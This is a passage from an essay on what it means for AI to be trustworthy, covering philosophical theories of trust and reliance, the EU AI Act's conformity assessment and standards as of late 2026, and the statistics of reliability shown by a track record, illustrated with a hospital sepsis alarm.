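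The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a harder case, in which he owns a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. His wife has to get to hospital quickly, but the robot refuses to drive through a red light and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its software left it no choice.

Some theories define trust as a rational prediction of what someone will do, whatever their motives. AI easily meets the conditions of these theories because people can have confidence in it, think it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. Ryan replies that these theories describe reliance rather than trust. A sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears the law may be perfectly predictable, and the women who work for him can rely on him without trusting him. Ryan also draws on O'Neill, who argues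 that people can trust someone with a poor record, as they do when they agree to an amnesty or a peace treaty. She adds that competent judges who see the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but needn't agree about whether to trust them.

O'Neill's second point strengthens the case for reliance, whether or not it supports premise 1. Two hospitals with similar patients and staff, and the same evidence about the same alarm, should reach the same verdict on it. If trust allows them to reach different verdicts, it is a poor standard for buying medical software.

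The examples offered for premise 1 persuade only readers who already use the word "trust" as Ryan does. Zanotti and colleagues observe that people disagree about what trust means and which relationships count as trust, so there are no neutral examples for testing a theory. People ordinarily say that they trust their bathroom scales and rely on their cardiologists. Premise 1 is plausible for trust between people, but the argument works only if it holds for every kind of trust.

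### Justified reliance

Ryan recommends replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", or dropping the phrase. Reliability would still cover much of what a hospital needs. Zanotti and colleagues quote a definition by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg in which reliance requires only supposing that the thing will work, which can fall short of believing it. By this definition, doctors can rely even on an alarm they doubt.

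How well a tool must perform to justify relying on it depends on the consequences of a failure and on what people would do without the tool. Most of the newer Epic model's alerts are false alarms, but a ward might still be justified in relying on an alert as a reason to look at a patient, since checking a false one takes a few minutes. It would not be justified in having alerts trigger antibiotic orders automatically, because most of the patients would not need the drugs.

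A doctor's justified reliance on the alarm doesn't require the alarm to have motives, so the category-mistake argument doesn't apply. But that reliance usually includes trust in whoever produced the evidence, because the doctor has seldom tested the alarm. In a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill argues that "at some point we just have to trust" and that no system of safeguards can remove this need, since no guarantee covers everything.

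Other philosophers think reliance can turn into trust. Zanotti and colleagues describe a theory by Andrea Ferrario and others in which a doctor first relies on a medical AI while revising their beliefs about how well it works. The doctor starts to trust the AI when they stop revising those beliefs and simply rely on it. This gives trust in machines a clear meaning, but it is an odd thing for a guideline to promote, because doctors would have to stop checking the AI's results to trust it, and stopping out of boredom would count.

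### A kind of trust made for machines

Zanotti and colleagues want to keep the word "trustworthy" because they think reliability leaves too much out. Some systems for detecting skin cancer match or beat doctors in testing, yet some perform significantly worse on dark skin. A defender of reliance could answer that such a system is not reliable for patients with dark skin, and that evidence of reliability has to include them. That addresses accuracy, but it doesn't help if the system is accurate for everyone and nobody can reconstruct how it reached a diagnosis or say who is responsible for a wrong one.

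Zanotti and colleagues begin by asking what the notion of trustworthy AI is for, instead of choosing a theory of trust and testing AI against it. In the European guidelines, technical robustness is one of seven requirements. Zanotti and colleagues conclude that the notion is meant to combine performance and ethical demands, and they propose a separate kind of trust for AI that shares a core with trust between people. Both kinds are based on reliability but also require something ethical that gives the trustor a further guarantee in a risky situation. Between people, this might be good will or a moral obligation; for AI, it is fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

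Their example is a colleague, Jessie, who holds an old ladder while you climb it. Jessie might get distracted, and the ladder might break, but Jessie has a moral obligation not to let you fall on purpose. Ethical constraints on an algorithm are supposed to add a similar guarantee to its good test results.

If there are two kinds of trust, premise 1 is true only of the kind between people, and the category-mistake argument fails. Zanotti and colleagues deny that this also justifies a special kind of trust for elevators and thermostats. They argue that AI systems work more independently and opaquely than other artefacts and increasingly make decisions with a huge impact on people's lives. They also reject stretching the word "reliance" to cover ethics, partly on the grounds that reliance can hardly capture risk and vulnerability, which are central to trust.

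That reason seems to conflict with their own example of reliance, a seat belt in a car accident, since a passenger in a crash is highly vulnerable. The comparison with Jessie is also weak. Jessie has a personal obligation, whereas an alarm treats men and women alike because developers built it to and somebody checked, so the guarantee depends on how well those people did their work. The appeal to what the notion is for also assumes that the guidelines use the word well, which Reinhardt disputes.

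Zanotti and colleagues mention a simpler solution in a footnote. Talk of trustworthy AI could be a metaphor, literally false but useful because AI systems share some features with trustworthy people. The guidelines would lose very little if we read them that way.

### Obligations that come from a function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) argue that AI systems do have obligations, which come from their functions. Roughly, a system is trustworthy for a task if it has an obligation to perform the task and a strong enough disposition to do so. Its function can come from its designers' intentions, or from its history, if people keep making and using such systems because of what earlier ones did. A navigation system, for example, has an obligation to navigate and to follow whatever norms help it navigate properly.

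This account gives the long lists of required properties a reason they otherwise lack. Safety, justice and explainability belong on a list when the system needs them to do its job properly. The account would also shorten some lists by removing properties irrelevant to that job.

For the first version of Epic's model, however, the two sources of function may conflict. Epic designed it around cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, while hospitals want such tools to warn them early. A model that identified billed cases well but late could meet an obligation based on its design while failing one based on why hospitals keep such tools.

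A system's function can also work against the person who depends on it. An insurer might use software to find pretexts for refusing claims. The software may do this very reliably, but a patient would be foolish to trust it. Simion and Kelp could reply that the software is trustworthy only for finding pretexts, which is not what the patient wants from it. That reply is consistent, but it gives the patient no grounds to object that the software is doing the wrong job. One solution would be to derive a system's obligations from its role in a practice such as medicine, where the norms already protect patients. The system's function would then matter less than the rules that doctors, patients and regulators have made.

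Somebody designed Hawley's shelf to hold things, so on the functional account it has an obligation to hold the vase and is trustworthy if it does so dependably. Perhaps that is acceptable, but "obligation" then means little more than it does when we say that a clock ought to keep time, and nobody resents a clock that doesn't.

### Trust in the people behind the system

Ryan accepts that people can trust the individuals and organisations that develop and use AI. For example, a buyer on eBay relies on the website and its algorithms, and trusts the company to deal with fraud. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a reply to Simion and Kelp, similarly argues that the technology has to be reliable and the other agents involved have to be trustworthy.

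Tavani and a fellow philosopher, Jeff Buechner, want to extend trust to the whole network, including its artificial members. They point out that a passenger can resent an airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee. But Ryan uses the same example to argue that trust in the airline as a whole doesn't pass down to each part, so it gives the passenger no reason to trust the airline's software.

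But a company isn't a person either. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, reports that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance did not apply to them. If she was right, the vendor and the hospital are in much the same position as the alarm, and trusting the institution instead of the machine achieves less than Ryan hopes. Some philosophers avoid this problem by treating trust in an organisation as trust in its members. Hawley's own emphasis on commitment also seems to allow for trust in companies, since they sign contracts and make public promises, and people resent companies that break them.

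*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) goes further than Ryan by treating trust as a moral relationship between people, which they build over time and a certificate can't confer. The paper draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. On this view, trust is mutual, and each side accepts obligations and some vulnerability. This corrects the guidelines' tendency, which Reinhardt noticed, to read as if organisations could produce trust on their own, although the other party has to grant it and can withdraw it.

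The paper derives four principles for developers: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and "design publicity", which means explaining the values and reasons behind a design as well as how it works. It applies them to an imagined tool that advises doctors on antibiotics. Clinicians, pharmacists and patients would help define success, for instance as less inappropriate prescribing without delays in treatment. A dashboard would show doctors how often the tool fails. If its advice harmed a patient, the team responsible would have to acknowledge the failure, investigate it and work to repair the damage.

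These duties are sensible and fall on people, but the paper offers no evidence that they would produce better-placed trust, and it concedes that it has no metrics for evaluating trust. It also slips at one point into calling the AI "a benevolent partner in care", which credits the tool with the good will that the relational view requires of people. Mutual vulnerability is also difficult to arrange in a hospital, because a patient may die if the alarm fails, while the vendor may lose a customer. The paper acknowledges such imbalances and argues that the powerful party should make the commitments.

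### Trust as expecting a contract to be kept

Alon Jacovi and colleagues, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), offer a definition for computer science that leaves out good will. It has four parts:

- A contract, C, states what someone expects the system to do.
- An AI model is trustworthy to C if it is capable of keeping C.
- A person trusts the model to C if the person thinks it is trustworthy to C and accepts being vulnerable to what it does.
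- This trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it.

A person's trust in a model is warranted if some change in the model's ability to keep the contract would alter that trust, and unwarranted if no such change would. Distrust is likewise warranted when the model's failings cause it.

Naming the contract prevents much confusion. In the dispute over Epic's first model, for example, each side judged the model by a different contract. A contract can also cover fairness, such as by requiring an alarm to catch the same share of cases among women as among men.

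*Trust in AI* (2022) scores a model's trustworthiness as roughly P(f keeps C | E), the probability that model f will keep contract C given evidence E about its behaviour. The probability is subjective, so two hospitals may start from different estimates. Each must then weigh its score against the consequences of failure when deciding how closely people should supervise the model.

People can come to trust a trustworthy model by seeing how it reasons or by observing how it behaves. A doctor may see that the alarm's score rises with the same signs that would worry the doctor, such as falling blood pressure. Or the doctor may not know how the alarm works, but have watched its alerts for months or read the results of tests on past patients. *Trust in AI* argues that being able to interpret a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interacting with it as a black box is both.

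That seems right for deciding whether to use the alarm at all, because a plausible explanation of a score does not make the score accurate. It is less convincing for a single patient. A doctor who can see that the score jumped because somebody mistyped a temperature has good reason to ignore that alert, however accurate the alarm has been so far.

The idea of warranted trust also distinguishes cases that look the same if we only compare how much someone trusts a system with how trustworthy it is. For example, two doctors might work on a ward with a good alarm. One trusts whatever the hospital installs, while the other records which alerts turn out to be right. Both trust the alarm about as much as it deserves, so both have justified trust in the CDEI's sense. Then an update makes the alarm much worse. (Whether it is still the same system is a separate question. In *A Trustworthiness-based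 Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) argues that this depends on whether it has kept its trustworthiness.) Within weeks the second doctor trusts the alarm less, but the first doctor's trust hasn't changed.

The first doctor's trust was appropriate before the update, but only by luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction in general terms, stating that warranted trust will mostly be appropriate but appropriate trust need not be warranted. A survey taken before the update would have found both doctors' trust equally appropriate, with no sign that one of them would keep following the alarm once it became unreliable.

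The hospital can make the first doctor's trust in the alarm warranted without the doctor doing anything. If it tests every tool, repeats the tests after updates and withdraws those that fail, the doctor's trust then depends on how good the alarm is, because the hospital would remove a bad one or warn staff about it. If the hospital never tests anything, the doctor is merely lucky if the alarm is good. Trust in a tool can therefore be warranted by other people's testing, which matters because most people who depend on AI will never examine it themselves.

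However, the test as Jacovi and colleagues state it is too easy to pass. Almost any doctor would stop trusting an alarm that went off for every patient. A doctor who would notice that, but not a drop from catching 60% of cases to catching 40%, technically has warranted trust under the definition. In practice, we need to know how far performance has to fall, and for how long, before trust falls too.

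Ryan could fairly say that all this concerns reliance rather than trust, since the definition doesn't mention betrayal and the alarm has not agreed to any contract. Either the vendor has agreed to one or the user has merely assumed one. But the causal test applies equally well to reliance. A doctor's reliance is warranted if the alarm's good performance causes it, and a regulator can ask for warranted reliance without deciding whether machines can be trusted.

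### Where each view puts the duties

The choice of theory affects how a law or guideline should word its demands and whom it should hold to them.

| View | What a document should require | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Only people can be trusted (Ryan) | Reliable systems and trustworthy organisations | Developers, deployers and the individuals within them |
| AI has its own kind of trust (Zanotti and colleagues) | Fairness, transparency and human oversight as well as performance | Developers and deployers, who have to give the system these properties and keep checking them |
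| Trustworthiness comes from function (Simion and Kelp) | A stated function, and the properties the system needs to fulfil it | In the first instance the system; in practice whoever designs it or decides its use |
| Trust is a moral relationship (*Beyond Abstract Compliance*) | Work with affected communities, openness about failures, and repair | Developers, deployers and institutions, with communities sharing decisions |
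| Trust is in a contract (Jacovi and colleagues) | A stated contract, and evidence that the system keeps it | Whoever offers the system under that contract |

Only the functional account gives the machine obligations of its own, and even then nobody can penalise an alarm for failing to meet them. Ryan worries that calling the machine trustworthy helps its makers disown responsibility for it. Careful drafting can reduce that risk whichever theory is correct. For example, the rule "The vendor must test the alarm on men and women separately and give the hospital the results" makes it clear who is at fault if the rule is broken, whereas "The alarm must be fair" does not. Supporters of any of these views could accept the vendor rule. O'Neill would also want the results in a form that the ward's staff can use, since a nurse deciding whether to believe an alert can't use evidence that only the vendor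 understands.

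## Trustworthiness established before release

European policy requires vendors to test an AI system and show that it is trustworthy before any patient relies on it. Trust then depends partly on design. Developers work through a list of requirements, record how they met each one, and offer the record as a reason to trust the product.

### From a questionnaire to a law

The mildest way to establish trustworthiness before release is the European expert group's self-assessment questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. One of its questions is whether the training data are up to date, complete and representative of the place where the system will work. When answering it for a sepsis alarm, a vendor that trained its model on data from large teaching hospitals might realise that it knows little about how the model would work in small ones.

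The questionnaire has no pass mark, and nobody outside the organisation has to see the answers. Some questions also require developers to have already made the judgement they most need help with. Laux and colleagues quote one from the 2019 version, about whether developers can measure if a system is making "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". Developers have to decide for themselves how many inaccurate predictions are unacceptable, and if they set the limit at the system's current error rate, the system will meet it.

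The AI Act of 2024 made part of the list compulsory. The European Commission writes on its web page *AI Act* that the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most AI almost unregulated. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of them have a counterpart among the expert group's seven, but they leave out environmental well-being.

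### From requirements to a CE mark

The legal requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, but the Act gives no figure, and no single figure would suit both a sepsis alarm and a program that sorts job applications. Technical standards have to supply the detail, and the Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Publication makes it a "harmonised" standard for the purposes of the Act.

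A provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market) does not have to follow harmonised standards. If it follows them, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements those standards cover, which is called a presumption of conformity. The presumption extends only to those requirements, a limit the European Commission includes in its request to the standards bodies, so following a standard on data quality creates no presumption about human oversight. An authority can also still show that the system falls short. Few providers will want to ignore the standards, though, because they would then have to demonstrate conformity entirely by other means.

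The people who write the standards therefore decide much of what the law means in practice. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, described in a letter a complaint that the public cannot see the agendas and minutes of the committee drafting the AI standards. She called such issues significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. The Ombudsman has since asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

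Next comes the conformity assessment, which the provider carries out either alone or with a "notified body", an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The table shows the rules under the Act as amended in July 2026 by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | When the high-risk rules apply |
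|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification (Annex III) | The provider, if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams (Annex III) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as medical devices and toys (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the law on that product requires, with the AI requirements added to the assessment | 2 August 2028 |
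| Products such as machinery and aircraft (Annex I, Section B) | Whoever the law on that product requires; most of the AI Act does not apply directly | Set by the law on that product; 2 August 2028 for machinery |

If the system passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the claim that the system meets the law. It then adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles, and can sell the system throughout the EU. An alarm that only just meets the requirements carries the same mark as one that far exceeds them.

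### The sepsis alarm's route

A vendor that wants to sell a sepsis alarm to hospitals in the EU first states the alarm's intended purpose, then chooses tests and accuracy measures to fit it. If the vendor claims only that the alarm identifies sepsis, and not that it warns of sepsis before doctors notice, the alarm can pass an assessment even if it would fail at early warning, which is harder. Hospitals would have to read the statement of purpose closely to notice this limit.

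Software intended to predict or diagnose disease is a medical device under EU law. If it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, the current medical devices regulation puts it in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. From class IIa upwards, an outside assessor, called a notified body, must take part in the assessment. A missed case of sepsis can kill, so a sepsis alarm is unlikely to fall into the lowest class. Because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, it is also high-risk under the AI Act.

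The vendor follows a single procedure, the one for medical devices, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of it. The notified body also checks the vendor's quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it develops, tests and updates its products. It can ask for the training and test data, and if the vendor's tests don't satisfy it, it can demand more or run its own. The same procedure would apply if the vendor sold the alarm for sorting emergency patients by urgency, a use that Annex III lists separately.

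This route may change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) suggested moving medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which would mean that most of the AI Act no longer applied to them directly. CPME (2026), which represents Europe's doctors, responded by asking for further guidance "without changing current frameworks". The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

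Hospitals may also tune the alarm on their own patients. If the vendor planned for the tuning and covered it in the original assessment, the mark stays valid. If a hospital changes the alarm in an unforeseen way that affects its compliance, the hospital can legally become the provider and need a new assessment. The European Parliament and Council made this easier in July 2026 by requiring the original provider to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes, and to give it technical access for testing. The rules on reassessment answer part of Loi's question about when a system stops being the one that people decided to trust, but they can only be applied if somebody notices that the system has changed.

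### What applies in December 2026

Almost none of the Act's high-risk requirements bind the vendor yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026 and to products such as medical devices from August 2027. The Omnibus postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by a year, because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. A sepsis alarm that carries a CE mark today has met the law on medical devices, but the mark isn't evidence that anyone has assessed the alarm against the AI Act.

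Not every alarm on the market will have to comply in August 2028. A vendor that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model by then can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030. Hospitals could not replace all their software at once, so there is a practical case for the exemption. But it also gives vendors a reason to release a product early and then leave its design alone, even though the software ought to improve.

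The standards are further behind than the law. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then a revised one. In October 2025, they announced exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It gained legal status as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the parliament's researchers updated a week later, describes the rest as still in development.

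The one standard that exists covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it sets requirements for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. A vendor that follows it can show that it has a procedure for testing and correcting faults, but the standard does not specify how accurate a sepsis alarm should be. The drafts most relevant to trust, a two-part "AI trustworthiness framework" covering logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, are among those still to come. Until then, providers and notified bodies have to work out for themselves what "appropriately accurate" means.

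### Acceptable risk as a stand-in for trustworthiness

Laux and colleagues analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, looking mainly at AI in public institutions. They object less to the paperwork than to the underlying idea that, in effect, a system is trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. The Commission considered lack of trust a main reason why Europeans were slow to take up AI, so it proposed conformity assessments to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". But the assessments were about risk. The proposal banned systems that posed unacceptable risks, and it required the risks that remained in high-risk systems to be acceptable.

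Accepting a system's risks is different from finding it trustworthy. A hospital with no better way to catch sepsis might accept the risks of a mediocre alarm without thinking that the alarm deserved much trust. The final Act still equates the two. Its preamble repeats the sentence about a high level of trustworthiness, and Article 9, which the Omnibus did not amend, requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

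That phrase does not specify who decides what is acceptable. Tests can show that an alarm misses four in ten cases at a given threshold, but whether that is acceptable depends on what people value and who bears the harm. Laux and colleagues found that the proposal left most such judgements to AI developers, and they repeat an earlier criticism that developers have a financial interest in the answer. They acknowledge that there is a case for relying on experts, who know more about the technology than officials do and may weigh costs and benefits better than the public. But they draw on political theory to argue that knowing more about a risk does not entitle anyone to a greater say in whether others should take it.

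Almost all of this criticism holds for the uses in Annex III, most of which providers still assess alone. It is weaker for the sepsis alarm, because a notified body can challenge the vendor's judgement. The notified body is only a second expert, though, and the procedure does not require anyone to ask patients what they would accept. Unlike the proposal, the final Act gives some people a right to have a decision explained to them, but this right covers systems listed in Annex III and not medical devices as such.

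Laux and colleagues also object that an assessment divides systems into those that may carry the mark and those that may not, although trustworthiness comes in degrees and can fade after release. They are right about the mark but less convincing about the law as a whole, which treats risk management as a process that continues throughout a system's life, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, and obliges providers to monitor their systems after sale. The remaining problem is that buyers see the mark but seldom see any of the later work.

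Finally, Laux and colleagues question whether the Act can make people trust AI at all. Studies find a strong correlation between trusting the institutions that manage a risk and finding the risk acceptable, but they do not establish which causes which. If trust in institutions comes first, people will accept the experts' verdict on AI only if they already trust the Act and those who apply it. If acceptance comes first, trust depends on how AI turns out in practice and how the public judges it, and the public may see risks very differently from experts. In either case, an expert's finding that a risk is acceptable does not produce trust by itself. Laux and colleagues mention Dutch software that predicted welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods and a Danish system that profiled families to find vulnerable children. Both uses of automated decision systems drew widespread criticism and ended.

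### How far to reduce a risk

Providers must reduce risks before anyone judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and lawmakers disagreed about how far they must reduce them. The 2021 proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. During the negotiations, the European Parliament favoured requiring that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable".

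The argument for the stricter wording is that "reasonable" lets vendors take cost into account. A vendor could decide that another round of testing on elderly patients was too expensive for the lives it might save, and call that reasonable. The same issue has come up with medical devices. The 2012 European edition of the industry's main risk-management standard warned manufacturers that they could not stop at "as low as reasonably practicable" for economic reasons.

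The case against a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" is that, taken literally, the duty never ends. There is always another test to run, and patients go without the sepsis alarm in the meantime. Reducing some risks also increases others. A vendor can reduce missed sepsis cases by lowering the alarm's threshold, but this also causes more false alarms, and at a threshold of zero the alarm would flag every patient. Nobody who supports the duty wants that, so they need some limit.

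The medical devices regulation defines reducing risks "as far as possible" as reducing them as much as one can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. This rules out a requirement of zero risk but does not let a vendor skip a useful test to save money, which seems right.

The final AI Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible", which leaves no obvious room for considering cost. But the duty covers only risks that they can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate information. A patient's lawyer will start from "technically feasible", and a vendor's lawyer from "reasonably". The sepsis alarm also falls under the medical devices regulation, which has its own definition of risk reduction. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where product laws like this one already protect people as well as the AI Act does,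 so that it can limit the overlapping duties. That might clarify which wording applies.

### Relying on signals that one cannot check

In *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, Ho and Caals (2024) defend the Act on the grounds that nobody has the time or knowledge to investigate everything they depend on. A patient with a fever, for example, is in no position to read a vendor's technical documentation. If trust required such investigation, hardly anyone could trust anything. People usually trust under conditions that indicate trustworthiness, and Ho and Caals argue that the Act's purpose is to create those conditions.

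Providers, deployers and public bodies share the work of assessing AI systems. Providers examine their systems, deployers monitor how they are used, and public bodies supervise both groups. The legal requirements then serve as what Ho and Caals call proxies of trustworthiness, which can be checked in place of trustworthiness itself. A notified body cannot inspect an alarm's trustworthiness directly, but it can check whether the vendor tested the alarm on suitable data and wrote honest instructions. A doctor who sees the CE mark relies on this work without repeating it. Trustworthiness in this sense belongs more to the whole arrangement than to any one device. It can therefore extend even to a system that nobody can fully explain, since explainability is one of several conditions and the others may compensate for its absence.

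This is a good answer to anyone who thinks trust is reasonable only when people have checked for themselves. It is a weaker answer to Laux and colleagues, who could agree that people need signals and still ask whether this signal tracks the right thing. Under the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues, a doctor's trust in the mark is warranted if a worse alarm would have been less likely to get it. Whether a worse alarm would have been less likely to get the mark depends on how demanding the standards are and how carefully notified bodies work, and so far there is almost no experience of either for the AI requirements.

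An example from Ho and Caals points to the same gap. They imagine inspecting a healthcare facility and finding its procedures up to date and comprehensive. We might call the facility reliable, they write, yet still not trust it if we doubted that the staff cared about patients or would apply the procedures faithfully. They use this to show that people can trust an institution and not merely rely on it. But it also shows that patients can still have these doubts when the procedures are complete, and EN 18286 is a standard for procedures.

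Ho and Caals do not think the ordinary proxies suit regulatory sandboxes, where developers try out new systems under an authority's supervision, or testing in real-world conditions before release. These settings are meant to show how a system behaves, so nobody can yet vouch for it. They argue that trust here has to be participatory, with those involved cooperating more closely and new proxies emerging as regulators learn. The European Parliament and Council have since extended the Act's provisions on real-world testing to products such as medical devices, from July 2026. A vendor could then try its sepsis alarm on a working ward before putting it on the market, if it also meets the rules for medical research.

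### What a test before release can show

An assessment before release is good at finding certain faults. If a sepsis alarm uses antibiotic orders to make its predictions, a reviewer can see from the design that it may detect only cases doctors already suspect. The documentation shows where the training data came from and which patients they left out, and test results show how often the alarm was right for the test patients. Unlike a track record, this evidence is available before anyone comes to harm. A vendor that expects a review may also fix some problems beforehand.

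Test results apply to other patients only as far as those patients resemble the ones in the test. Even if an alarm's error rates stay the same, a larger share of its alerts will be false where fewer patients have the condition. Suppose an alarm catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 5% of other patients. The vendor tests it in an intensive care unit where 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. It flags 60 of them and 45 others, so 57% of its alerts are correct. On a general ward where 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it flags 12 of them and 49 others, so only 20% of its alerts are correct, and nurses there will learn to expect a false alarm.

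Rare failures are hard to find even among patients like those in the test. An alarm that fails for one patient in 100 has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 patients without a failure (0.99^300), so an alarm that fails for none of 300 test patients could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. To lower that upper limit on the failure rate to one in 1,000, the vendor would need to test the alarm on about 3,000 patients without a failure. The vendor may never find that many patients in a small group, such as pregnant women with a particular heart condition.

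Testing on more patients would not show how the system performs in conditions that the test did not include. A hospital may change its blood-test equipment, a new infection may spread, or doctors may start waiting for the alarm before they examine anyone. The vendor can anticipate some of these changes and test for them, and the Act requires it to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but it can't test for changes that nobody has thought of. A safety case, in which the vendor argues from its evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use, at least requires the vendor to state the conditions it assumes.

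Hospitals can make some use of the same information. Once the high-risk rules apply, the vendor's instructions will have to state the accuracy the vendor tested for and any known circumstances that could affect it. If the instructions show that every test patient was an adult, a children's hospital will know that the mark on the alarm is no evidence about its own patients.

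## Trust grounded in a track record

If the vendor tested the alarm only on adults, a children's hospital can still ask how it has performed on children in hospitals that already use it. People choose surgeons and airlines largely by track record. Because a track record comes from real patients and staff, it can cover situations that nobody thought to test. But it supports weaker conclusions than most people expect, and a software update can invalidate even those.

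### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI system writes prescriptions, and doctors who check the first 100 find no mistakes. The system may be perfect, or it may make mistakes so rarely that none has come up yet. A short calculation gives the highest mistake rate that still fits the record.

Let *p* be the chance of a mistake in any one prescription. If the prescriptions are independent of each other, the chance of *n* in a row without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value left solves the equation

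(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms turns this into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 100 prescriptions without a mistake, the upper bound on the mistake rate is about 3%. Lowering that bound tenfold takes ten times as many prescriptions without a mistake.

The 3% bound means that a system with a higher error rate would have less than a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes in 100 prescriptions. It does not mean that the system makes mistakes 3% of the time, or that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3%. A single mistake among the 100 prescriptions would raise the bound to about 4.7%.

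To calculate the probability of future successes, we need a starting belief about *p*. Someone who knows nothing about the system and treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely should, after *n* successes, put the chance that the next *m* uses all succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 100 correct prescriptions, the chance that the next one is also correct is 101/102, or about 99%. The chance that the next 100 are all correct is 101/201, or about 50%. The chance of seeing no mistakes stays above 95% for only the next five prescriptions.

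*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same result for running time. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no other information should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. The paper also applies the formula to companies that ask for trust because their methods have always worked. If all five of a company's previous products were successful, the next one has a one in seven chance of falling short.

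This starting belief is harsh because it gives a new system only an even chance of getting its first case right, and nobody would let a system with those odds write prescriptions. A hospital normally knows something about how developers built and tested a system, which can make the same record much stronger evidence that the system can be trusted.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

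Some software has to fail far less often than once in 1,000 uses. Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, engineers would have to run one copy for more than a million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would still wait an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few to measure a rate.

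Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause them. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times as long as the expected wait for the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times as long. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

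Few uses of AI need aviation's standard, and some software can run much faster in a test than in real life. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month in use but can process it in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to reach the one-in-a-billion level. A sepsis alarm can similarly process millions of stored records in a test.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective newsletter article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also complain that readers credited them with a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate, when their view was that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly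 collect.

### How AI breaks the assumptions

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the cases are independent, that future conditions resemble past ones, that somebody notices each failure, and that the system stays the same. All four assumptions are doubtful for AI systems.

**Independence.** At the University of Michigan, the updated Epic model scored the typical patient 93 times, according to Wong and colleagues. Counting each score as a separate use would make the record look almost a hundred times longer than it is. Software also repeats its mistakes. If a prescribing system misreads the name of one drug, it may do so for every patient who takes that drug, and 1,000 prescriptions without an error are poor evidence of reliability if none were for those patients.

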